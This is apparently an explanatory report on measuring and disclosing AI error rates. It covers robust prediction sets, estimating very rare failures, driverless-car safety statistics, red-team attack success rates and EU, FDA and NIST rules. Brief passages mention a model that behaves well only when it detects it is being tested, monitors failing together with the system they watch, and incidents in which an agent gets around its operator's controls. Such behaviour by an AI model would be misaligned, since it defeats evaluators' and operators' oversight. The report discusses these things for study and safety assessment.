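| Data set | Longest change allowed | Original scores | Improved method |
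|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 10 of 10 labels | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 100 of 100 labels | 18.3 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 1,000 of 1,000 labels | 59.1 |

These attacks are small, since a change of length 0.125 could alter one colour value by about 32 levels out of 255. Using a larger number of noisy copies makes the sets smaller, but each copy requires another run of the classifier. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of copies from 256 to 4,096 reduced the average set size from 2.3 labels to 1.8.

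Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduce the number of copies by measuring something simpler: how often a label's score on a noisy copy passes a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold so that, for at least 90% of unattacked images, the right label passes on at least 60% of copies. An attack of length *r* cannot lower that share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − *r*/σ), by the same formula as for certified classifiers. With σ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25, this is 40%. The set therefore includes every label that passes on at least 40% of copies, with a small correction for estimating the shares. One calculation covers every image, and about 150 copies are enough on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the best earlier method returned all 1,000 labels at a 90% target, even with 2,000 copies.

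*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) aims to reduce the number of noisy copies of the input to one. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) avoids noise by analysing the network directly, which requires access to its weights. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report prediction sets half as large for the same size of attack.

All these guarantees assume the attacker stays within the limit, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also assume clean calibration data. They add that nobody has yet connected this kind of robustness to ordinary distribution shift. A clinic's new camera could easily change every photograph by more than 0.25.

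### Sets of free-text answers

The split method works unchanged when a language model answers a multiple-choice question, with the options as labels. Free text has no list of possible answers to score, so developers sample several answers from the model and choose among them, but the sample may not include the right answer. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that the usual score is then undefined for some calibration questions, and accounts for these failures in the calibration.

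Suppose that the model's samples contain no right answer for 150 of 999 calibration questions. A cautious developer would give those questions an infinite score. The 900th smallest score, which sets the threshold for 90% coverage, would then be infinite, and even returning every sampled answer would give only about 85% coverage. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this limit the "matchability ceiling". It also separates overall coverage from coverage on questions where the sample contains a right answer. In this example, 90% coverage on questions with a right answer in the sample would mean only about 76% coverage overall.

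Different wordings of one answer would also fill up a set, so this method groups sampled answers by meaning and returns groups instead of individual answers. It tunes one setting to make the sets as small as possible and uses separate data to fix the threshold. Choosing both on the same questions could make the sets too small to include a correct answer often enough on new questions.

The guarantee also depends on how sampled answers are matched to the reference answer. If a language model does the matching, the guarantee applies to the model's verdicts, which may be wrong. Suppose the model labels 90% of sets as containing a correct answer, but 5% of those sets don't contain one. If it never rejects a set that does, the true coverage is 85.5%.

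Other researchers keep a single response and delete claims with too little support, so that a chosen share of responses contain no false claims. This suits long answers, because ten alternatives would be tedious to read. However, a method could also meet the target by deleting every claim.

### The trouble with very large sets

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a method can achieve any coverage by returning every possible label. The defences that returned all 1,000 ImageNet labels did this. Even a classifier that assigned random scores to ten labels would meet a 90% target with sets of about nine labels. Critics can fairly say that coverage alone shows almost nothing about how good a system is.

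The criticism is weaker when developers report set sizes alongside coverage. A large set shows that the model can't narrow down the answer, which is more useful than one wrong answer given with high confidence. Small sets can help people make decisions. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cite a 2024 study by Cresswell and colleagues in which prediction sets made people's decisions faster and more accurate.

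Reporting the average set size isn't enough either, because small sets may be wrong more often than large ones. Suppose the clinic's classifier returns a single condition for 600 of 1,000 patients and several conditions for the other 400. If 510 of the single answers are right and 390 of the larger sets contain the right condition, coverage is exactly 90%. But the single answers, which staff are most likely to act on without checking, are right only 85% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size, which would reveal this difference. The clinic could then require a second opinion on single answers too, or calibrate with a different score.

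## How can the probability of very rare errors be estimated?

Prediction sets usually aim to contain the right answer 90% or 95% of the time, which allows errors in 10% or 5% of cases. Some errors have to be far rarer because the system runs so often. If a language model gives dangerous medical advice once in a million queries, a billion queries will produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. If the rate is one in a billion, the expected number of dangerous answers is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models in use answer billions of queries a day, but test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands.

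### The cost of direct testing

The rule of three gives the amount of failure-free testing that supports a claim with 95% confidence.

| Claimed failure rate | Testing without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 trials |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million trials |
| Below 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

The trials must be independent and drawn from the conditions of use. A single failure raises the required number of trials from 30,000 to about 47,000. A system has a good chance of passing only if its true error rate is well below the claimed rate. A system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 gets through 30,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 does so 74% of the time.

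Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance of any failure in a billion queries. The failure rate then has to be below about 1 in 20 billion. Demonstrating that takes 58 billion test queries without a failure, which is 58 times as many queries as the system would handle in use.

Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*). That requirement led Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, to argue that often no one can demonstrate that a system meets such a target. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also states that such tests can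 hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Also in 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined possible ways around the problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures developers find and fix, still needed too much testing. Running several separately written versions of a program didn't solve the problem either, because the reliability calculation assumes the versions fail independently.

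The same assumption matters when a developer adds a monitor to an AI system. Suppose the system and the monitor each miss one dangerous request in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same request once in 100 million. But if 1% of the dangerous requests that get past the system also get past the monitor, both miss one in a million, a rate 100 times higher. To confirm the lower figure, testers would need about 30,000 requests that had got past the system, and finding those would take about 300 million dangerous requests.

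### How far does a driverless car have to drive?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

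Proving that the cars are better than people takes longer. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate, the distance is

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2.$$

Testing whether a fleet's death rate is 20% lower takes 11 billion miles of driving, for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (*z* values of 1.645 and 0.842). Testing for a 5% reduction takes 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing for a 20% reduction in the injury rate takes only 161 million miles.

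*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this calculation and similar ones from the car industry rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little at 11 billion miles, where about 99 deaths are expected. But for a fleet that is 90% safer, the formula requires only 70 million miles. Human drivers would have a 47% chance of covering that distance without a death, so a record of no deaths would be almost no evidence that the fleet is safer. Exact calculations require 275 million miles if there are no deaths, 435 million if there is one and 578 million if there are two.

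Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, almost the first of those distances. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% rarer. These figures imply about three such crashes, where the human rate predicts 58. The exact 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

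The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. One death would raise it to 1.75. The human rate is also a poor match, since it includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo therefore has good evidence of fewer serious crashes, but it can't yet establish a lower death rate from its mileage alone.

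Waymo did the analysis itself, though it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. People often fail to report their crashes. Waymo adjusts for this when comparing injuries but not when comparing serious injuries, so its advantage in serious injuries may look smaller than it is. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. In July, Waymo said it would soon start driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and that it was putting its system into a new car model. The miles already driven are evidence about the new cities and cars only to the extent that they resemble the old ones.

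Kalra and Paddock mainly concluded that test drives can't establish before release whether self-driving cars are safe, and that conclusion has held up well. Waymo collected its evidence after release, by running a taxi service.

### Testing where failures are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by choosing failure-prone inputs more often than they ordinarily occur. The tester then corrects for this by weighting each input by its ordinary frequency divided by its frequency in the test. This is the same kind of weighting that adapts an old test to new data.

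Suppose an AI system fails on 1% of damaged files, which make up one input in 10,000, and never on anything else. Its failure rate is one in a million. A tester with 10,000 ordinary inputs would almost certainly see no failures. If half of the 10,000 are damaged files, the tester will see about 50. Each failure is weighted by the damaged files' share of ordinary inputs divided by their share of the test, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14% of the estimate.

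Suppose the system also fails on 10% of files that mix two languages, which are another 1 in 10,000 of its inputs, and the tester doesn't know this. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. The other half of the test will contain a mixed-language failure only about 5% of the time. In the other 95% of tests, the estimate is still about one in a million, and its standard error is small, so the tester has no sign that it is wrong. When a mixed-language failure does appear, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 200 in a million. The estimates are right on average over many tests, but a developer who runs only one will get an estimate that is far too low or far too high.

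### Estimates from inside the model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular token as the next one. To find the true probabilities and check the estimates against them, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

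Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. They used gradients to find input tokens that made the target more likely. One treated each position separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens. It did better on the larger models.

A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), can produce an estimate without finding an input that fails. It records the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token, for *n* ordinary inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This gives *n*² artificial cases, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these cases that would produce the target token. Although the two parts are uncorrelated, they may still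 depend on each other at extreme values, and then the estimate is wrong. Butler and Finelli raised the same independence problem about separately written programs.

Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD on average. Wu and Hilton still see a case for methods like QLD, which they illustrate with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Someone who knows how the function behaves can still estimate the probability by treating the output as random.

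The ranking also depended on an adjustment that Wu and Hilton made before scoring. Many estimates were exactly zero, which their scoring formula can't handle, so they adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

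They also add a method that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It replaces the rest with copies of the survivors, moves the copies slightly at random, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If one in ten survives each of seven rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD could do better because it tends to guess too high. That bias may be welcome in a safety decision, but it doesn't guarantee that any given estimate is high enough.

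The setup in these experiments is far simpler than a deployed system. The models were tiny, Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently, and the rare event was a single output token. Harmful behaviour in an agent usually involves a long series of tokens and actions.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested larger models. They start from the fact that a model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still comply occasionally. Each query therefore has an elicitation probability *p*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method has four steps:

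1. Measure *p* for each query in a test set, from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/*n* to forecast the highest score among *n* queries, and convert it back into a probability.

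The line has the form

$$\log\frac1n=a\,\psi_n+b,$$

where ψₙ is the score that one query in *n* exceeds. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest values behave in many kinds of random data.

In an invented example, the top 1% of 1,000 queries have a *p* of at least 10⁻⁴, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻³. This tenfold increase in rarity shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The worst of 100,000 queries should have a *p* of about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%.

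To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

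Most of these tests used the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but can be extremely small. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword, and the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Forecasts of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. The method seems useful for warning a developer of a coming problem, but too rough to support a claim such as "below one in a million".

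The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think that reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic chart. This is optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and a new kind of failure may appear in that range. For example, if one query in ten million contains a phrase that always defeats the model's training, the ten worst of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not contain that phrase.

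### Adding evidence from outside the test

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, perhaps from an earlier version's record. A Bayesian calculation can combine this knowledge with the test results, but for very rare failures the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior belief, which nobody can really justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements about the prior and assumes the worst about the rest.

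Suppose an assessor is willing to say, before testing, that there is a probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most some higher limit *b* is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

In the worst case, the error rate has probability θ of being exactly ε and is otherwise just above *b*, where a dangerous system is most likely to pass the test by luck. If θ is 90%, ε is one in a million and *b* is 1 in 10,000, about 7,500 error-free trials give 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than *b*, a quarter of the usual 30,000. If θ is only 50%, the assessor needs almost 30,000 trials.

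The guaranteed confidence in the prior claim of "at most one in a million" stays at 90% however many trials the system passes, because the assessor's other 10% could be on error rates just above that limit. After a single failure, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero even for the weaker limit of 1 in 10,000, because the assessor's 90% may all have been confidence that the system was perfect, which the failure has disproved.

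This seems the most honest way to use other evidence, because it shows how much of the final confidence comes from the assessor. Such evidence is harder to obtain for AI. An engineer can sometimes argue from a program's simple design that it has no faults, but can rarely do so for a neural network with billions of parameters. A previous model's good record is weak evidence about a retrained one unless somebody can explain why the two should fail in similar ways.

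### Shifts and attackers

Each of these estimates applies only to the mix of inputs used to produce it. If damaged files rise from one input in 10,000 to one in 100, the first system's failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If only the mix of inputs has changed, importance sampling works better than the other methods because the tester can put the new frequency into the weights. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and suggest using past queries or a small public trial to approximate this.

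Wu and Hilton suggest the more ambitious approach of defining a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might meet, then estimating the probability of catastrophe on it. They are concerned with a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The estimate would have to be accurate at extremely low probabilities, and catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model couldn't meet the definition by accident.

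An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them from any of these distributions. Someone who discovers that damaged files cause failures will send only those, and at 1% per attempt needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of success, even though the average failure rate is one in a million. In the extrapolation example, an attacker who finds the worst of the 100,000 queries can get the same 95% chance by sending it another 145 times. The queries in Jones and colleagues' misuse tests came from simulated attackers who didn't adapt to the model's replies, so a real attacker might find a query that works much better.

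The forecasts can still help defenders search for rare errors. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap attacking model or fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

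## What should developers disclose about errors, and what must they?

A developer who says only that a mail filter has a 2% error rate leaves buyers to guess whether the figure applies to their own mail. A usable report needs at least ten things:

1. The population and dates of the test. Without them, buyers can't tell whether the test mail resembled theirs, or whether it is older than the latest kind of spam.
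2. The exact model version and harness. Providers sometimes replace a model but keep its name, and GPT-6 Astra's two error rates on ARC-AGI-3, 37.3% and 0.1%, differed only in the harness.
3. The number of cases and runs. One error in 50 and 100 errors in 5,000 are both 2%, but the first is compatible with a true rate of 10%. A single run also can't show whether the same cases fail every time.
4. The interval and the method behind it. Readers may take a bar of one standard error for a 95% interval, and an interval that ignores clusters can be much too narrow.
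5. Errors by type and subgroup. A missed illness and a false alarm have different costs, and an average of 2% can include 20% for one kind of message.
6. Results under named shifts. Otherwise a hospital may assume that a rate measured elsewhere will hold for its own patients.
7. The threat model and the number of attempts. An attack that succeeds in 5% of scenarios at the first attempt may succeed in most of them within 100.
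8. The accuracy of the judge or answer key. If the key has mistakes, even a perfect system will appear to make errors.
9. Abstentions. A system that skips the harder half of its cases and gets the rest right can claim an error rate of zero.
10. Conditions that nobody tested. Readers may otherwise take a missing result for a good one.

### A sample report

Here is such a report for the mail filter. All of it is invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

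| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population and dates | 500 messages drawn at random from one company's mail in March 2026, 100 of them spam |
| System | Filter version 3.1, default settings, attachments removed |
| Runs | Three, with identical labels each time |
| All errors | 10 of 500, or 2.0% (1.1% to 3.6%) |
| Missed spam | 8 of 100, or 8.0% (4.1% to 15.0%) |
| Blocked wanted mail | 2 of 400, or 0.5% (0.1% to 1.8%) |
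| English messages | 7 errors in 490, or 1.4% (0.7% to 2.9%) |
| Portuguese messages | 3 errors in 10, or 30% (11% to 60%) |
| Interval method | Wilson, treating messages as independent; no sender supplied more than two |
| Shift: half of all mail is spam | 4.25% errors, calculated from the rates above and not measured |
| Attack | Sender knows the type of filter, may add five words and has 200 trial messages: 50 of 100 spam messages delivered (40% to 60%) |
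| Answer key | A second person rechecked 100 labels and disagreed with one |
| Abstentions | None |
| Not tested | Other languages, attackers with more trials, tampering with the training data |

Which rows matter depends on the buyer. A company that worries about losing orders will look at the 0.5%, and one with an office in Portugal will see that ten messages are too few to settle the question. The interval for the attack accounts only for which spam messages happened to be in the test, not for a cleverer attacker.

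The check of the answer key also matters because wrong labels can inflate the measured error rate. If one label in 100 is wrong, independently of the filter's errors, the filter's true error rate is about 1%, half the measured figure. But one disagreement in 100 is compatible with anything from 0.2% to 5.4% of labels being wrong, so wrong labels could explain very few of the ten errors or all of them. Rechecking the labels for those ten would take a few minutes and show how many of the errors were real.

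### What the public record contains

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how far published results fall short of this kind of report. They combined results from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions into one database of about 102,000 results (101,843 in the paper's abstract, 101,955 in its main text), covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. To decide what to look for, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who run AI tests or rely on them.

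One proposed minimum for rerunning an ordinary test is the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents, it also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these entries. The plan and limits were missing for every agent result. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party had reported the same model on the same benchmark, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers had filled in none.

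A field may be empty even when the developer withheld nothing. The details may be in a PDF that nobody copied into the database, and some models don't let testers set a temperature. But the minimum is very lenient. It doesn't include the seed or the hardware, so even the other 3.5% of results may be impossible to repeat exactly. The 96.5% is therefore better evidence of how little readers can learn from public databases than of how secretive developers are.

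Descriptions of the benchmarks themselves were also sparse. The median benchmark had three of the 28 fields that Reuel and colleagues looked for (10.7%), partly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the collection from which the researchers took these descriptions.

Missing details can also mislead readers about what a score measures. One example in the paper is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 "on MATH", a well-known set of mathematics problems. The score, reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis, is for a subset called MATH-500.

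Independent checks were rare, and 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. That threshold doesn't account for chance. If System B from the first section, which has a 90% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, were tested twice, its two scores would differ by more than 5 points about a fifth of the time. Readers can't tell how many of the 94 disagreements are due to chance without knowing the number of cases and runs.

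Developers were the only source of results much more often for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). This is unfortunate because agent results depend heavily on the harness.

### How developers' own reports differ

Developers' reports on new models vary most in what they disclose about attacks. Anthropic's recent system cards give the number of scenarios and attempts, with separate rates with and without safeguards. Readers can calculate intervals from these counts, such as the zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5.

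OpenAI's robustness score for GPT-5.5 probably means that 3.7% of attacks succeeded, but it doesn't show how precise that rate is. The 95% confidence interval would run from 2.7% to 5.1% if there were 1,000 attacks, but from 1.6% to 9.8% if there were about 100 and four succeeded. Google gave no rate for Gemini 3.

Arawjo found that charts of AI test results rarely show 95% intervals. Two hundred attempts to trick an agent show how well it resists attacks, but not how reliably it does ordinary tasks, such as booking the same flight correctly 200 times. Google's Humanity's First Exam is one test that repeats ordinary questions.

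When disclosure is voluntary, the more open company can look less safe. A developer that publishes the attack success rate after 100 attempts gives journalists a large number to quote, while they have no such number for a competitor that publishes nothing. This is a good argument for requiring every developer to report the same things.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act set out the main duties for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover the robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, any foreseeable circumstances that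 could affect them, and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people.

Neither article sets a maximum error rate or requires a confidence interval, repeated runs or an attack success rate. Article 15 requires protection, where appropriate, against adversarial inputs and tampering with training data, but a provider can comply without telling buyers how often attacks succeed. The instructions don't have to state the number of test cases. Regulators can see more, because the technical file must include test logs and signed, dated test reports. An ordinary mail filter isn't high-risk, so its developer has none of these duties.

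A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The European Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards were late. Those standards are supposed to turn "appropriate level of accuracy" into something that a laboratory can measure.

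General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Developers of the most powerful ones must carry out and document adversarial testing, though the Act doesn't require them to publish a success rate. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, as well as validity both inside the test and in real-world conditions.

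American rules for medical software are more specific about statistics. For software that detects suspected disease on medical images, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires test data with enough cases from important patient groups to estimate performance, with a confidence interval, for each group. The labelling must summarise the tests in detail, including the characteristics of the data and the results. Makers of connected devices also need a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, but the law doesn't require an attack success rate.

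The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, proposed wider advice for medical devices that use AI. It covers results by subgroup, estimates of uncertainty and, where relevant, tests of repeatability. It isn't binding, but a company that ignores the FDA's advice can expect more questions before its product reaches the market.

### What official guidance recommends

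Most guidance on testing language models is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. It appears still to be a draft. The guidance is for technical staff who test models, and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and claims that don't go beyond what the benchmark measured. (A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistical models.)

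The draft lists the number of runs per question as a setting, chosen by weighing cost against uncertainty. In a comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers ask for repeated runs to be a basic requirement, with the variation on each task reported. They also want testers to record how confident the system was in each answer, which the draft doesn't cover. An agent that returns ten results in the wrong format can have the same error rate as one that deletes a database. The draft mentions measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice, but the researchers want every report to include the worst outcomes and the range of severity.

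They also propose that developers state whether a claim is about an assistant that a person supervises or a system that works alone. A 90% success rate may be good enough for a supervised assistant but far too low for a system working alone. This disclosure would take almost no work and would prevent a common misunderstanding, so it seems the easiest of their proposals to adopt.

The international network, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published advice for independent testers in July 2026. It recommends running each question several times and reporting a standard error or interval with every result. It also recommends checking automatic judges against human judges on a representative sample, and recording the provider, code version, settings and whether the model's safeguards were on. The advice doesn't cover attack testing or most issues specific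 to agents.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. It suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for that score, though it calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. If a model gets 80% right on a benchmark of 500 questions, using only a quarter of them for the score widens the confidence interval from about 3.5 points either way to about 7. A tester with a small benchmark might do better to adjust prompts on a different one.

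| Rule or guidance | Status | Intervals | Repeated runs | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Not required | Not required, though protection is |
| FDA rules on software that detects disease on images | Binding | Required for important patient groups | Not specified | Not required |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Advice | Recommended | Recommended where relevant | Not required |
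| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Recommended | Left to the tester | Not required |
| International network, 2026 | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended | Outside its scope |

None of the five requires a developer to report how often attacks succeed, so readers who want that figure depend on companies to volunteer it or on outside testers to measure it.

NIST is working on several related documents. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) offers a four-stage method for organisations that need to design their own tests. NIST (2026) has also published a new draft of its vocabulary for attacks, which could help developers describe threat models in the same words. It is open for comments until 18 December. NIST's latest draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super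 intelligence", the term that an executive order now requires American agencies to use for AI, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

NIST and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary steps for incidents in which an agent gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. One of the steps is to notify the government. An incident report can reveal a kind of failure that no benchmark covered, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many runs had no incident.

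### Is full disclosure worth the cost?

Running every test five times costs five times as much, which can be a serious expense for long agent tasks. A developer can repeat only a sample of the tasks instead. With 1,000 tasks, running each one once and a random 200 four more times takes 1,800 runs instead of 5,000, and still shows how often results change. The network suggests a small trial before the full test, and acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out which practices testers with little money should prioritize.

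The effort of reporting also doesn't justify most of the current omissions. Writing down the temperature and the length limit takes seconds, yet over 90% of the results in the Evaluation Cards database lack these entries. Filling in forms by hand takes more work, and Reuel and colleagues note that earlier documentation schemes of this kind did not catch on. Their answer is to collect the details automatically from testing software, so developers don't have to enter them twice.

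### Does disclosure help attackers?

Some details would clearly help attackers. A spammer could learn from the sample report that the filter gets three in ten Portuguese messages wrong, and the obvious next step is to write spam in Portuguese. Publishing the working attacks would help attackers even more.

The threat model, the number of attempts and the overall success rate are much less useful to an attacker than details of specific weaknesses, since an attacker can usually buy the product and try it. They help customers decide whether to add safeguards or keep the system away from sensitive data. A sensible compromise is to publish the rates at once, give details of specific weaknesses to customers and regulators, and make those details public after a fix. This won't work for every weakness, since some, like prompt injection, have no complete fix.

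### Can developers game a threshold?

If buyers insist on an error rate of at most 2%, developers have a reason to look for a test that produces one. A filter with a true error rate of 3% will make ten or fewer errors on 500 messages about 11% of the time. A developer who tests that filter on five separate samples of 500 and reports only the best result has a 46% chance of being able to report an error rate of 2% or less.

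Buyers can make this much harder by applying the limit to the upper end of the interval. A filter tested on 500 messages could then make at most three errors, and one with a true error rate of 3% would pass about once in 5,500 tests. But a good filter with a true rate of 1% would pass only about a quarter of the time. Its developer would need a larger test, so the objection about cost would apply again.

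Sealed test data are another defence. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme launched in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see. It starts with models that handle images and text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Sealed data stop developers from training on the answers, but a developer can still enter several versions and advertise the best result unless the rules require every result to be public.

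### Do readers understand error rates?

Many people misread probabilities, including those who use them at work. In *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), Gigerenzer and colleagues describe asking 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman was to have breast cancer if she tested positive. The test was much like the disease detector in general practice. One woman in 100 had cancer, and the test caught 90% of cancers and gave false alarms for 9% of healthy women. Only 21% of the doctors chose the right answer, about one in ten. Most chose 81% or 90%. After a training session on turning the percentages into numbers of women, 87% got it right.

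This is a reason to report error rates differently rather than withhold them. "Of 585 patients with an alarm, 90 were ill" is harder to misread than a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so the sample report gives counts beside its percentages.

Developers may also fear that an interval will make readers distrust the whole result. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), in experiments including one on the BBC News website. A numerical range lowered trust in the number only slightly, while a vague verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it more. The experiments used figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, and people may react differently to a product they are about to buy.

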